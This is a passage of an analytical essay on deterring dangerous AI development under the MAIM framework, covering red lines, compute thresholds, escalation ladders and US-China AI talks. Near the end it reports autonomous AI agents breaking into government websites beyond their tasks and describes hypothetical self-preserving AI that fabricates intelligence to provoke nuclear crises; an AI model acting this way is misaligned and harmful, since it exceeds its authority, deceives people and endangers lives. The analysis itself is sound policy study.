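Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, states could agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins and enforce them using the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM recommends. MIRI argues that this is circular, because states are supposed to obtain transparency by threatening sabotage, but the threat depends on a line they can monitor, which requires transparency. MIRI thinks states could avoid this problem only by threatening something else, such as other AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, which would be closer to blackmail.

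### When AI takes over research a little at a time

A rival can also approach a line so gradually that no single step seems to justify a response. Strategists call this salami slicing, and MIRI thinks MAIM is vulnerable to it, as do Wildeford and Delaney. MIRI compares the problem to deterring small encroachments in Ukraine and Taiwan. It also expects the help AI gives to AI researchers to increase smoothly.

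A builder that moves slowly may be able to raise q much further before an attack pays, even though the strike condition depends on how high q is and not on how suddenly it rose. An attacker that could not point to a clear violation would have more trouble justifying itself to allies and to its own public, so C would be higher. If s is 0.6 and L is 100, raising C from 30 to 50 raises the level q must pass for an attack to pay from 0.5 to about 0.83.

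Anthropic, for example, publishes an index of how much its model, Claude, contributes to its AI research and development. The index uses a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human involvement. One level below the top, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and about 26 per cent in August. By August it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

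Anthropic made these measurements itself, and Claude made many of the judgements. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and documents for July, and sorted them into 542 groups. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the index is too high.

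If the red line is full autonomy, the August figure is zero. A rival wanting to act just before Anthropic crossed the line would have to extrapolate from the share of work that Claude leads. If that share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be about 51 per cent in February 2027. But many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, and if the ratio of work that Claude leads to work that it doesn't lead grows by the same factor again, the share will be about 92 per cent by then. Even a share of 100 per cent would not cross the line, since people would still be supervising. A company could avoid crossing it indefinitely by keeping a few employees to approve whatever its AI systems proposed.

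OpenAI's milestones are no easier to use as red lines. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people still direct the work. OpenAI also claims strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The intern is presumably an assistant in the MAIM sense, while the researcher might be the start of a recursion, but OpenAI itself will decide when a system counts as a researcher.

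The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. But according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

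So Anthropic's progress had probably almost doubled without any recursion. This is a serious problem for a red line at full autonomy, because it suggests a state could gain much of what its rivals fear while people still directed the research. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

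A government could instead base the red line on the speed of research, but the speed it finds would depend on what it measures. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, he inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

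Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a much larger number by working backwards from METR's result. AI improves through more training compute and through better software. Suppose these used to contribute one unit each, and compute grows no faster than before. To raise total progress from two units to four, software must then contribute three units, so it must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in a standard economic model rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about tenfold because good ideas become harder to find, though she calls the estimate very uncertain.

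A rival watching Anthropic could have read zero, 26 per cent, 1.9 or ten within a few months, depending on its choice of measure. If the red line were recursion in the literal sense, Anthropic had not crossed it and the rival should not have acted. A line that followed the purpose of MAIM would probably be closer to the doubled pace, because a leader that keeps speeding up leaves others further behind. But the figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, and other labs may have sped up too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other labs' models. Even with data on unreleased models, METR could not say with confidence whether progress had doubled, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to do better.

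The rival would also have been late. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the assessment on trust.

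An inexact red line may be enough to deter a country deciding how close to get to it, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but the state making the threat still needs a way to decide when to carry it out.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The red line could also depend on what a model can do, regardless of whether humans or AI did the research. MIRI reports that an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities.

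Virology shows how hard such a line would be to apply. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some leading models without bioweapons safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology benchmarks. Benchmarks consist of test problems, so the models might still have been much less useful in a real laboratory than an expert. A government with a red line at "expert-level virology" would have had to decide whether it meant benchmark scores or usefulness in a laboratory, and several companies might have crossed the line before anyone noticed.

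MIRI's broader objection is that AI capabilities are general. A company that trains a model to program better, for instance, will probably also make it better at AI research, even if the company only wants to sell programming tools. A red line at the ability to do AI research would therefore have to cover much of normal product development, and would lose much of the appeal of a narrow line.

Testing also happens too early to be conclusive. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also make a finished model much more capable with further training or with scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and organises its work on long tasks. A model could therefore pass its tests and cross the red line months later. Foreign governments would have to judge its capabilities from a distance, perhaps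 by using spies to find out what the developers thought of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also have doubts about halts that depend on tests. Armed forces want AI that can hack or operate autonomously, so a test that reveals these abilities may make a government keener to continue. They raise this objection to voluntary halts, and would presumably say that threats can still work when governments won't stop voluntarily. But a red line around a capability that armed forces badly want will be hard to enforce.

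### A threshold for training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most robust tracker of AI capabilities, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute a developer used and the resulting model's performance on standard benchmarks. Governments could also easily communicate a limit on compute, because it would be a single number.

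Monitoring a limit on training compute would be harder. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the calculations each chip can do per second, times the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, times the seconds of training. If a site ran 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations per second, at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, it would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 calculations. A rival might estimate the number and type of chips from satellite images and sales records, and use that to calculate the most computation the site could perform. But it would not know whether the chips had spent the 100 days on one training run, on twenty smaller ones or on answering customers' questions.

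A fixed compute threshold also becomes weaker over time, because better algorithms get more out of each calculation. If algorithmic progress tripled the value of each calculation every year, a model trained just below the threshold two years from now would be as capable as one trained today with nine times the permitted compute. METR's assessment suggests that this is a practical problem, because faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. A rival that watched only compute would have noticed nothing unusual. Governments could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and companies keep that information secret.

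### Earlier lines at data centres and chip factories

MIRI concludes that deterrence should start much earlier and prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, rather than police its last stage. It suggests drawing red lines at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, which are hard to hide because they are physical. An early line also leaves more time to respond, because a state that crosses it is still far from having anything dangerous.

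A limit on the size of data centres is hard to set. Companies have already built very large ones, and Epoch AI's trend has the computing capacity of the largest site doubling every seven months. At that rate, a limit at four times the capacity of today's largest site would be reached in about 14 months. A limit below today's largest would require owners to dismantle equipment that cost them billions, or oblige a rival to threaten sites that serve millions of customers. A size limit also assumes that frontier training will keep needing many chips in one place. Barnett and Scher think this need currently makes AI projects easy to see and sabotage, but they warn that it could change.

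A red line at chip fabrication would not cover chips that companies already own. The location of the factories is also awkward. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to AI chip production, so a line between the United States and China would partly concern factories in the place where the two countries are perhaps most likely to fight anyway.

MIRI admits that its proposal would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. The loss could be very large, since the same chips that might train a superintelligence can also help to design medicines or run a business. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the drawbacks of the international halt they favour, and think the halt might have to last for decades. They accept the delay because they consider human extinction the likely alternative. People who think loss of control is unlikely, or who mainly worry about falling behind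 China, will see a large and certain loss in exchange for protection against a danger they doubt.

Early lines may also be hard to back with severe threats. The evidence of danger would be too weak to justify an early attack on the chip supply, so nobody would believe a threat to bomb a new chip factory. Refusing to sell the factory the machines it needs is easier to justify, because C is much lower. If q is 0.1, L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 2, the refusal would prevent an expected loss of 5, which is more than C, so it would be worth doing. American export controls on chips already work roughly like this. The early lines that MIRI favours therefore seem better suited to mild measures such as trade restrictions, and threats of serious sabotage are more believable when attached to later ones. A government could use both kinds of line, though it would be much better able to tell when an early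 line had been crossed than a late one.

### Limits in treaties and company policies

Much public discussion of AI red lines is about limits that no foreign state has threatened to enforce, such as those a company adopts for itself or governments propose for a treaty.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a current example. As Cotra explains, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches it when it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration. In early November, Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

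Even with this fairly careful definition, people could disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.7. That is below the threshold if AI alone must have doubled the pace, but arguably meets it if progress need only have roughly doubled, with AI as the main reason.

Within a company policy, such a disagreement does little harm. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised new safety and security measures and a report on where the company stands against the policy. If Anthropic declares the threshold crossed too early, it loses some time and money. A foreign government that made the same mistake about a red line it enforces with hostile action might start a war. Companies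 can therefore use thresholds that are early or a little vague. The drawback is that Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Treaty limits can rely on information outsiders would not normally have, because members can agree to inspections along with the limits. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development before they need them. In their judgement, the risk of war is low under a coordinated halt and high under mutual threats of sabotage.

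Some proposals combine a treaty with a threat against countries that don't sign it. MIRI cites a 2023 *Time* article in which its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The moratorium would therefore be a treaty commitment for signatories and a red line for other countries.

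## How can red lines and threats be communicated without being misread?

A red line deters a rival only if the rival knows roughly where the line is and what will follow from crossing it. If an attack comes anyway, the victim needs to understand how far the attacker intends to go. A government that mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war may respond as if it were already at war.

### The rungs of the escalation ladder

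Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers should clarify the escalation ladder in advance, much as nuclear rivals once mapped the steps that could lead to a launch. Their example has five rungs separated by thresholds. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what the victim would notice.

| Rung | Threshold the attacker crosses to reach it | Examples | What the victim would probably notice |
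|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None | Reading developers' messages, tapping employees' devices, spying on facilities | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training, making chips fail more often | Poor results or unreliable hardware |
| Overt sabotage | Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code | An obvious attack, perhaps by an unknown attacker |
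| Physical attack | Kinetic | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | Explosions |
| Broader hostilities | Escalation to broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centres, threats to assets unrelated to AI | A war, or the threat of one |

Governments already spy on each other constantly, so espionage is the form of escalation least likely to start a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But an intruder who can read a lab's files can often alter them too, so a lab that finds an intruder may not be able to tell whether they came to spy or to do damage.

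An attacker crosses the covert sabotage threshold when it interferes with the project and tries to hide it. An employee planted or blackmailed by a foreign agency might tamper with training data. Hackers might corrupt the weights during training, or disrupt the software that deals with faulty chips. Stealing the weights also crosses this threshold, although it damages nothing. A country that regards such theft as ordinary spying could therefore cross the first threshold on its rival's ladder without meaning to.

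Beyond the overt sabotage threshold, the victim can hardly doubt that it has been attacked. The attacker might disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it. Beyond the kinetic threshold, the attacker uses physical force, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is probably unnecessary. They want states to improve their cyberattacks partly so that nobody has to use missiles.

The ladder lists power plants as targets for both cyberattacks and missiles. If a plant also supplies homes and hospitals, a cyberattack on it could kill more people than a missile fired at an isolated data centre. The ladder ranks attacks mainly by method, but a victim will probably judge them by the harm they do, so two governments could accept the whole ladder and still disagree about how serious a particular attack was.

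### What a shared ladder is supposed to achieve

Hendrycks and colleagues say deterrence holds only if each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge. This means that both sides know about it, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

Suppose China cuts the power to an American data centre that it believes is running a recursion. If both governments understand the escalation ladder, American leaders can recognise the attack as overt sabotage of one project, short of the harsher steps China could still take. China can expect this, so it has less reason to put its own forces on alert. If only China understands the ladder, American leaders may suspect that the blackout is the start of an attack on the whole country. Their preparations would then alarm China, even if China had planned nothing more.

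An escalation ladder can also slow a crisis down, because the attacker can stop after each rung and wait for an answer. But a well-understood ladder makes the lower rungs safer to use. A state that is confident its rival will treat hidden sabotage as a minor matter has less reason to refrain from it, so sabotage could become much more common even as wars become rarer.

### Why covert sabotage sends a poor signal

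Common knowledge is hard to reconcile with secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some cyberattacks because the victim may not notice them. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a disappointing model is weak evidence of sabotage. Secrecy limits the diplomatic damage, but the victim may never learn that its rival objected to anything.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state facing a determined rival should use escalating sabotage to communicate its discomfort, and that early escalations can themselves show that the rival has crossed a line if other communication has failed. This doesn't work if the rival's lab mistakes the sabotage for a software bug.

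Some invented numbers show how easily this could happen. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is sabotaging its training run. Sabotaged runs disappoint 80 per cent of the time, and untouched ones 30 per cent of the time. When a run disappoints, the chance that sabotage was involved is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.23

The lab should still think an ordinary failure more than three times as likely as sabotage. If the rival had announced that it would sabotage such projects, the lab might start out thinking sabotage 50 per cent likely, and the same disappointing run would raise that to 73 per cent. So a public ladder makes real sabotage easier to recognise, but it also means that a lab could more easily blame a government that had done nothing for a training run that was just badly designed.

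Even a lab that is certain it was sabotaged may not know who did it. This matters little if the saboteur only wants the project to fail, but sabotage meant as a warning works only if the target knows who is giving it. If Russia sabotaged an American lab and the United States blamed China, the United States might retaliate against China without learning of Russia's objection.

The attacker can misread the situation too. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival ignores demands and intermediate escalations and hardens its project, other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. But a lab that mistook the sabotage for a fault would carry on in much the same way, and might well improve its security for ordinary reasons. The attacker could then mistake this for defiance and escalate.

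An attacker could reduce this danger by privately telling the rival government what it had done and why. The rival would avoid public humiliation and could back down more easily. However, it would also learn that it had a security hole, so the attacker might lose a method of sabotage each time it sent such a message.

### Precise and ambiguous red lines

Words are a safer way to send a warning, but governments still have to decide how exact to be. If a red line is exact, a cautious rival can stop in time, but a less cautious one learns how far it can go. An ambiguous line should make a rival that dislikes risk stop sooner.

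Suppose a state announces that it will act when AI leads 80 per cent of a rival's AI research. The rival can go up to 79 per cent and feel safe. If the state says only that the line is somewhere between 60 and 100 per cent, and the rival thinks every point in that range is equally likely, then at 79 per cent the rival would see a 47.5 per cent chance that it had crossed the line. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, it would have to stop just short of 64 per cent, about 15 points earlier than if the line were exact. But if the rival wrongly assumed that the line was above 80 per cent, and the state was ready to act at 70, the rival would provoke an attack without realising it was close to one.

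Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can combine exact lines, deliberate ambiguity and continuing communication. Their main example of useful ambiguity is the American threat of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. The United States has not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be. Rivals seem reluctant to test the threat, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

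The absence of such an attack is fairly weak evidence that the threat worked, since rivals may have had no use for an American blackout in peacetime. The comparison with AI is also weak because a country gives up almost nothing by staying far away from an attack on a power grid, while staying far away from a line in AI research could mean giving up valuable products and falling behind competitors. Companies will therefore keep approaching the line for commercial reasons, and uncertainty about where it is will matter much more often.

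The nuclear threat could also cause a step on the escalation ladder to be misread. One example of overt sabotage, the third of the five rungs, is a cyberattack on a power plant that supplies a data centre. If the plant also supplied a city, the attacker might think it was still on the third rung while American leaders considered whether it had crossed a line they had linked to nuclear weapons. The vagueness of the threat, which protects the power grid, would then make a limited attack on an AI project more dangerous.

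Hendrycks and Khoja's other example is the law, where standards such as "reasonable" guide people's conduct without being exactly defined. Tax law, by contrast, relies on exact rules, and they say it is particularly fragile. Exact rules would have the same weakness in AI, because a company could keep a few people in charge of an automated lab just to stay below a red line set at full autonomy.

The point about vague standards applies less well to AI red lines. Courts have given "reasonable" much of its meaning through past decisions, and a neutral judge applies it. No state has ever openly enforced a red line around AI research, so there are no past cases to learn from. The state that felt threatened would also judge whether its rival had behaved reasonably, and it might act on that judgment by using malicious code against the rival.

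Hendrycks and Khoja accept that red lines cannot be arbitrarily vague, and they expect detailed talks between states to make ambiguous lines clearer over time. That seems the right direction. States can probably tolerate some doubt about which research would provoke sabotage, but they have much less to gain from doubt about whether an attack on one data centre is the start of something larger.

### A public promise not to attack

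RAND's Michael Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He suggests that the United States could make this official doctrine and support it with public assurances and transparency about its posture. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries don't expect it to subjugate them.

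He worries that threats would make governments scrutinise each other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity. He and his RAND colleagues had warned that this could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A promise not to attack would give each side less reason to interpret every surprise as preparation for a strike.

A public promise raises C in the strike condition, because a government that broke it would lose credibility with its allies as well as its rival. Suppose s is 0.6, q is 0.7 and L is 100, so that an attack would prevent an expected loss of 42. With C at 30, the government would gain by attacking. If the promise raised C to 45, it would not. But a government that feared for its survival might put L at 200, and the attack would then prevent an expected loss of 84, which exceeds even the higher C. So the promise would probably restrain leaders when tensions were moderate,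 but not in the crisis for which they most wanted it.

Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove the fear, partly because the United States and China trust each other too little. He sees such promises as a foundation for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

His strategy also calls for the United States to learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, which makes the promise harder to believe. Some of that knowledge would presumably come from spying, and China would have to trust that American intruders in its networks would only gather information. China could also point to American analysts who publicly advise their government to consider strikes on Chinese data centres.

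A government could combine a threat with a promise by pledging never to attack ordinary AI services while reserving the right to act against a recursion. This would reassure most of a rival's AI industry, but it would again require telling the two kinds of project apart, which is difficult.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have begun to build a way to talk about AI emergencies. Their officials held the first round of a new dialogue on AI during economic and trade consultations in September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

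During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American announcement was similar in substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November.

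Donald Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to use his term, but China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI". This could cause trouble for anyone who wants a red line at superintelligence in the strict sense, because an American warning about "Chinese SI" might refer to a future system that threatens the balance of power or to an ordinary chatbot.

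Bessent gave more detail in a speech in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the talks should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. The countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release.

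The announcements did not make clear what counts as an "incident" or who would be at each end of the line. In The Straits Times, Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. If model theft counts, the channel would cover an act on the second rung of the MAIM ladder, and a government that had ordered a theft would have to decide whether to report it.

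Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the most specific agenda in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved on the Chinese side had told it that time was too short in September, so the governments planned to take up concrete questions in November. The article suggests that they should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle:

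- which incidents each side must report
- how quickly it must report them
- what information it must share
- what happens if it doesn't

The article also argues that without reports there can be no record of cases, and so no way to learn how the risks are developing. Such a record could slowly supply the examples that Hendrycks and Khoja's legal comparison lacks, and each government could learn from them what the other considers serious.

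Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. An oral understanding that only one side has described makes it hard to judge later whether the other side broke it.

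The leaders' meeting was separate from the round of official talks due by the end of the month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reported that both governments had confirmed those talks for 27 November and were preparing them within their trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Both articles appeared before the 27th, so they can't confirm that the delegations met.

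Placing the dialogue within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He already know each other and meet regularly, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. An emergency line would be more dependable if officials kept it open during such disputes. It would also need people who understand cyberattacks to be available at any hour, which isn't the usual work of a finance ministry.

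Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A channel for communicating about incidents requires much less of either government, because neither has to limit its own AI development to use it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported in September that an AI error had brought the American military close to seizing a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The article describes an intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

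Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* is the fullest retelling of the incident. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake. One source told CNN that the error "almost started a war".

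The account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the analyst used a commercial or government chatbot. China might also have only protested if the ship had been boarded. Still, four sources described how advanced the preparations were, so the story is worth taking seriously.

The US-China channel for AI incidents did not yet exist, and it might not have helped. American officials thought they were dealing with smuggling, so they would have had no reason to use it. Asking Beijing about the cargo would also have warned the crew if the report had been true. The channel would have been more useful after a boarding, when American officials could have explained the mistake before China decided how to respond.

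The agreement that Bessent described would not have prevented the error either. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) emphasises that people supervised the AI throughout. A person asked the question, circulated the answer and prepared to act on it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The analyst's report suggests that they might do so without realising it.

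A similar mistake could easily occur under MAIM. An analyst might give a chatbot electricity records, job advertisements and intercepted messages from a Chinese lab, and get back the answer that the lab had begun a recursion. Once that answer was formatted as an official report, leaders might treat it as established. It would be harder to check than a ship's cargo, because the evidence would be inside someone else's software.

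### AI agents that act without orders

During Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out online tasks by themselves, broke into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. *US v China* (2026), a Straits Times commentary by Cory Alpert, calls the incident the first to raise the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without a political decision.

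Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States, but China would have more reason to. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. In the passage The Straits Times quotes, he says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction.

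A hotline can deliver a reassurance quickly but can't make it believable. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry, the American government would say that nobody had ordered the attack, whether or not that was true. The denial would therefore give China almost no information.

The American government would need to add something that a guilty state would be reluctant to provide. It could shut the agent down while Chinese officials watched the traffic stop, share records of the agent's instructions, or help to repair the damage. OpenAI would first have to hand over those records, which might reveal how its models work. The government would also need to hear about the breach in time. According to Australia's prime minister, the agent breached the government website in June, about three months before the news broke during Xi's visit. OpenAI may have told Australian officials earlier,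 but even a few days' delay could be too long in a crisis.

Covert sabotage would weaken such reassurances further. A state that follows the MAIM ladder wants its rival to know that it is willing to corrupt AI projects in secret, which will make its claims that an intrusion was an accident harder to believe. An incident channel would probably be more useful if both governments gave up covert sabotage, or at least agreed to admit it privately when asked. Either agreement is likely to be hard to negotiate.

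### An AI as the third party in a nuclear crisis

The cases so far involve mistakes or agents pursuing a narrow task. A third party could also deliberately bring about a war between two nuclear states, which strategists call a catalytic nuclear war. They have usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda argues in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) that it could also be an AI agent.

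Panda is referring to what researchers call self-sovereign AI, a system that can pay for its own computing and keep itself running without human help. It might earn money from small jobs or steal it from banks. People would find it much harder to shut down because it would not depend on one company's data centre. Panda thinks such systems are probably getting closer.

The AI would not need access to nuclear weapons. In one of his scenarios, it poses as an amateur analyst of missile programmes and builds an excellent record. During a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that one country has moved warheads to a forward base. The other country's intelligence service trusts the source because it has always been right, so that country raises the readiness of its own forces. In other scenarios, the AI pays criminals or militias to start fighting on a disputed border, or carries out a cyberattack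 that appears to come from one of the two countries.

Panda also suggests a motive for an AI to want a crisis between two nuclear powers. If the two were competing to regulate AI development and computing, their efforts might threaten the data centres the AI depended on, and a crisis could then be useful to it. MAIM's threats against data centres would create the same motive.

These scenarios require an AI that has money, patience and a good understanding of international politics, and that values its own goals above avoiding a nuclear war. Panda accepts that a reasonably well-aligned agent should not set out to cause such a war, but he thinks more ordinary goals, such as acquiring computing power, could still produce bad outcomes. An AI starting a crisis unintentionally seems considerably more likely, because agents have already broken into government systems while pursuing other tasks.

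Some of Panda's scenarios would affect the US-China channel itself. An AI that got into a poorly protected communications network could send false messages from one government to the other, to inflame or calm a crisis. The governments would therefore need a way to authenticate messages, such as codes that officials exchange in person, and a second line for confirming anything surprising.

Finding the AI might not end the crisis either. Panda points out that without firm proof of who was responsible, a frightened government might conclude that its adversary controlled the AI. The adversary would then have to prove that it did not, which is far harder than proving that it did. Records of which models had been running in its data centres would help, but in a crisis neither government would have much time to decide how much to show the other.

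## What can each side see of the other's AI work, and what would transparency add?

A government accused of secretly building a superintelligence would also have to prove that it wasn't. Its accuser could see its data centres quite well from the outside, but the proof would have to come from inside them.

### What is visible from outside, and what is not

A foreign intelligence service can study satellite photographs, track chip sales, and estimate a site's power use from its substations and cooling equipment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes training clusters as promising to monitor because of physical signs like these.

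None of this shows what the chips are computing. Power readings over time reveal a little more, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify a cluster's work this way if its owner were a state trying to deceive the observer.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres as signs of progress. New algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data could matter as much, and none of them is visible in a photograph. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after building it with far less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models. R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and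 Trump administrations. They found out about it when DeepSeek published the model, but a government hiding a dangerous project would not publish its work.

Arnold thinks the United States is easier to watch than China, because American labs have lax security and China's government is far freer to surveil its own people. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which Americans can study directly. Either country might spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

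The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more optimistic that each side will see the other's breakthroughs. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, they assume that advances will stay fairly public because private companies lead the field and profit from publicity. This may be true of finished products, but METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration as well as it did only because Anthropic gave it data on unreleased models.

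### Two ways to be wrong

A government watching a rival can miss a real breakthrough (a false negative) or mistake ordinary work for one (a false positive). In Arnold's examples, American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese lab had started using a powerful new model architecture, or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

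An intelligence service that raises the alarm on weaker evidence will miss fewer dangerous projects but accuse more harmless ones, so it is hard to reduce both errors at once.

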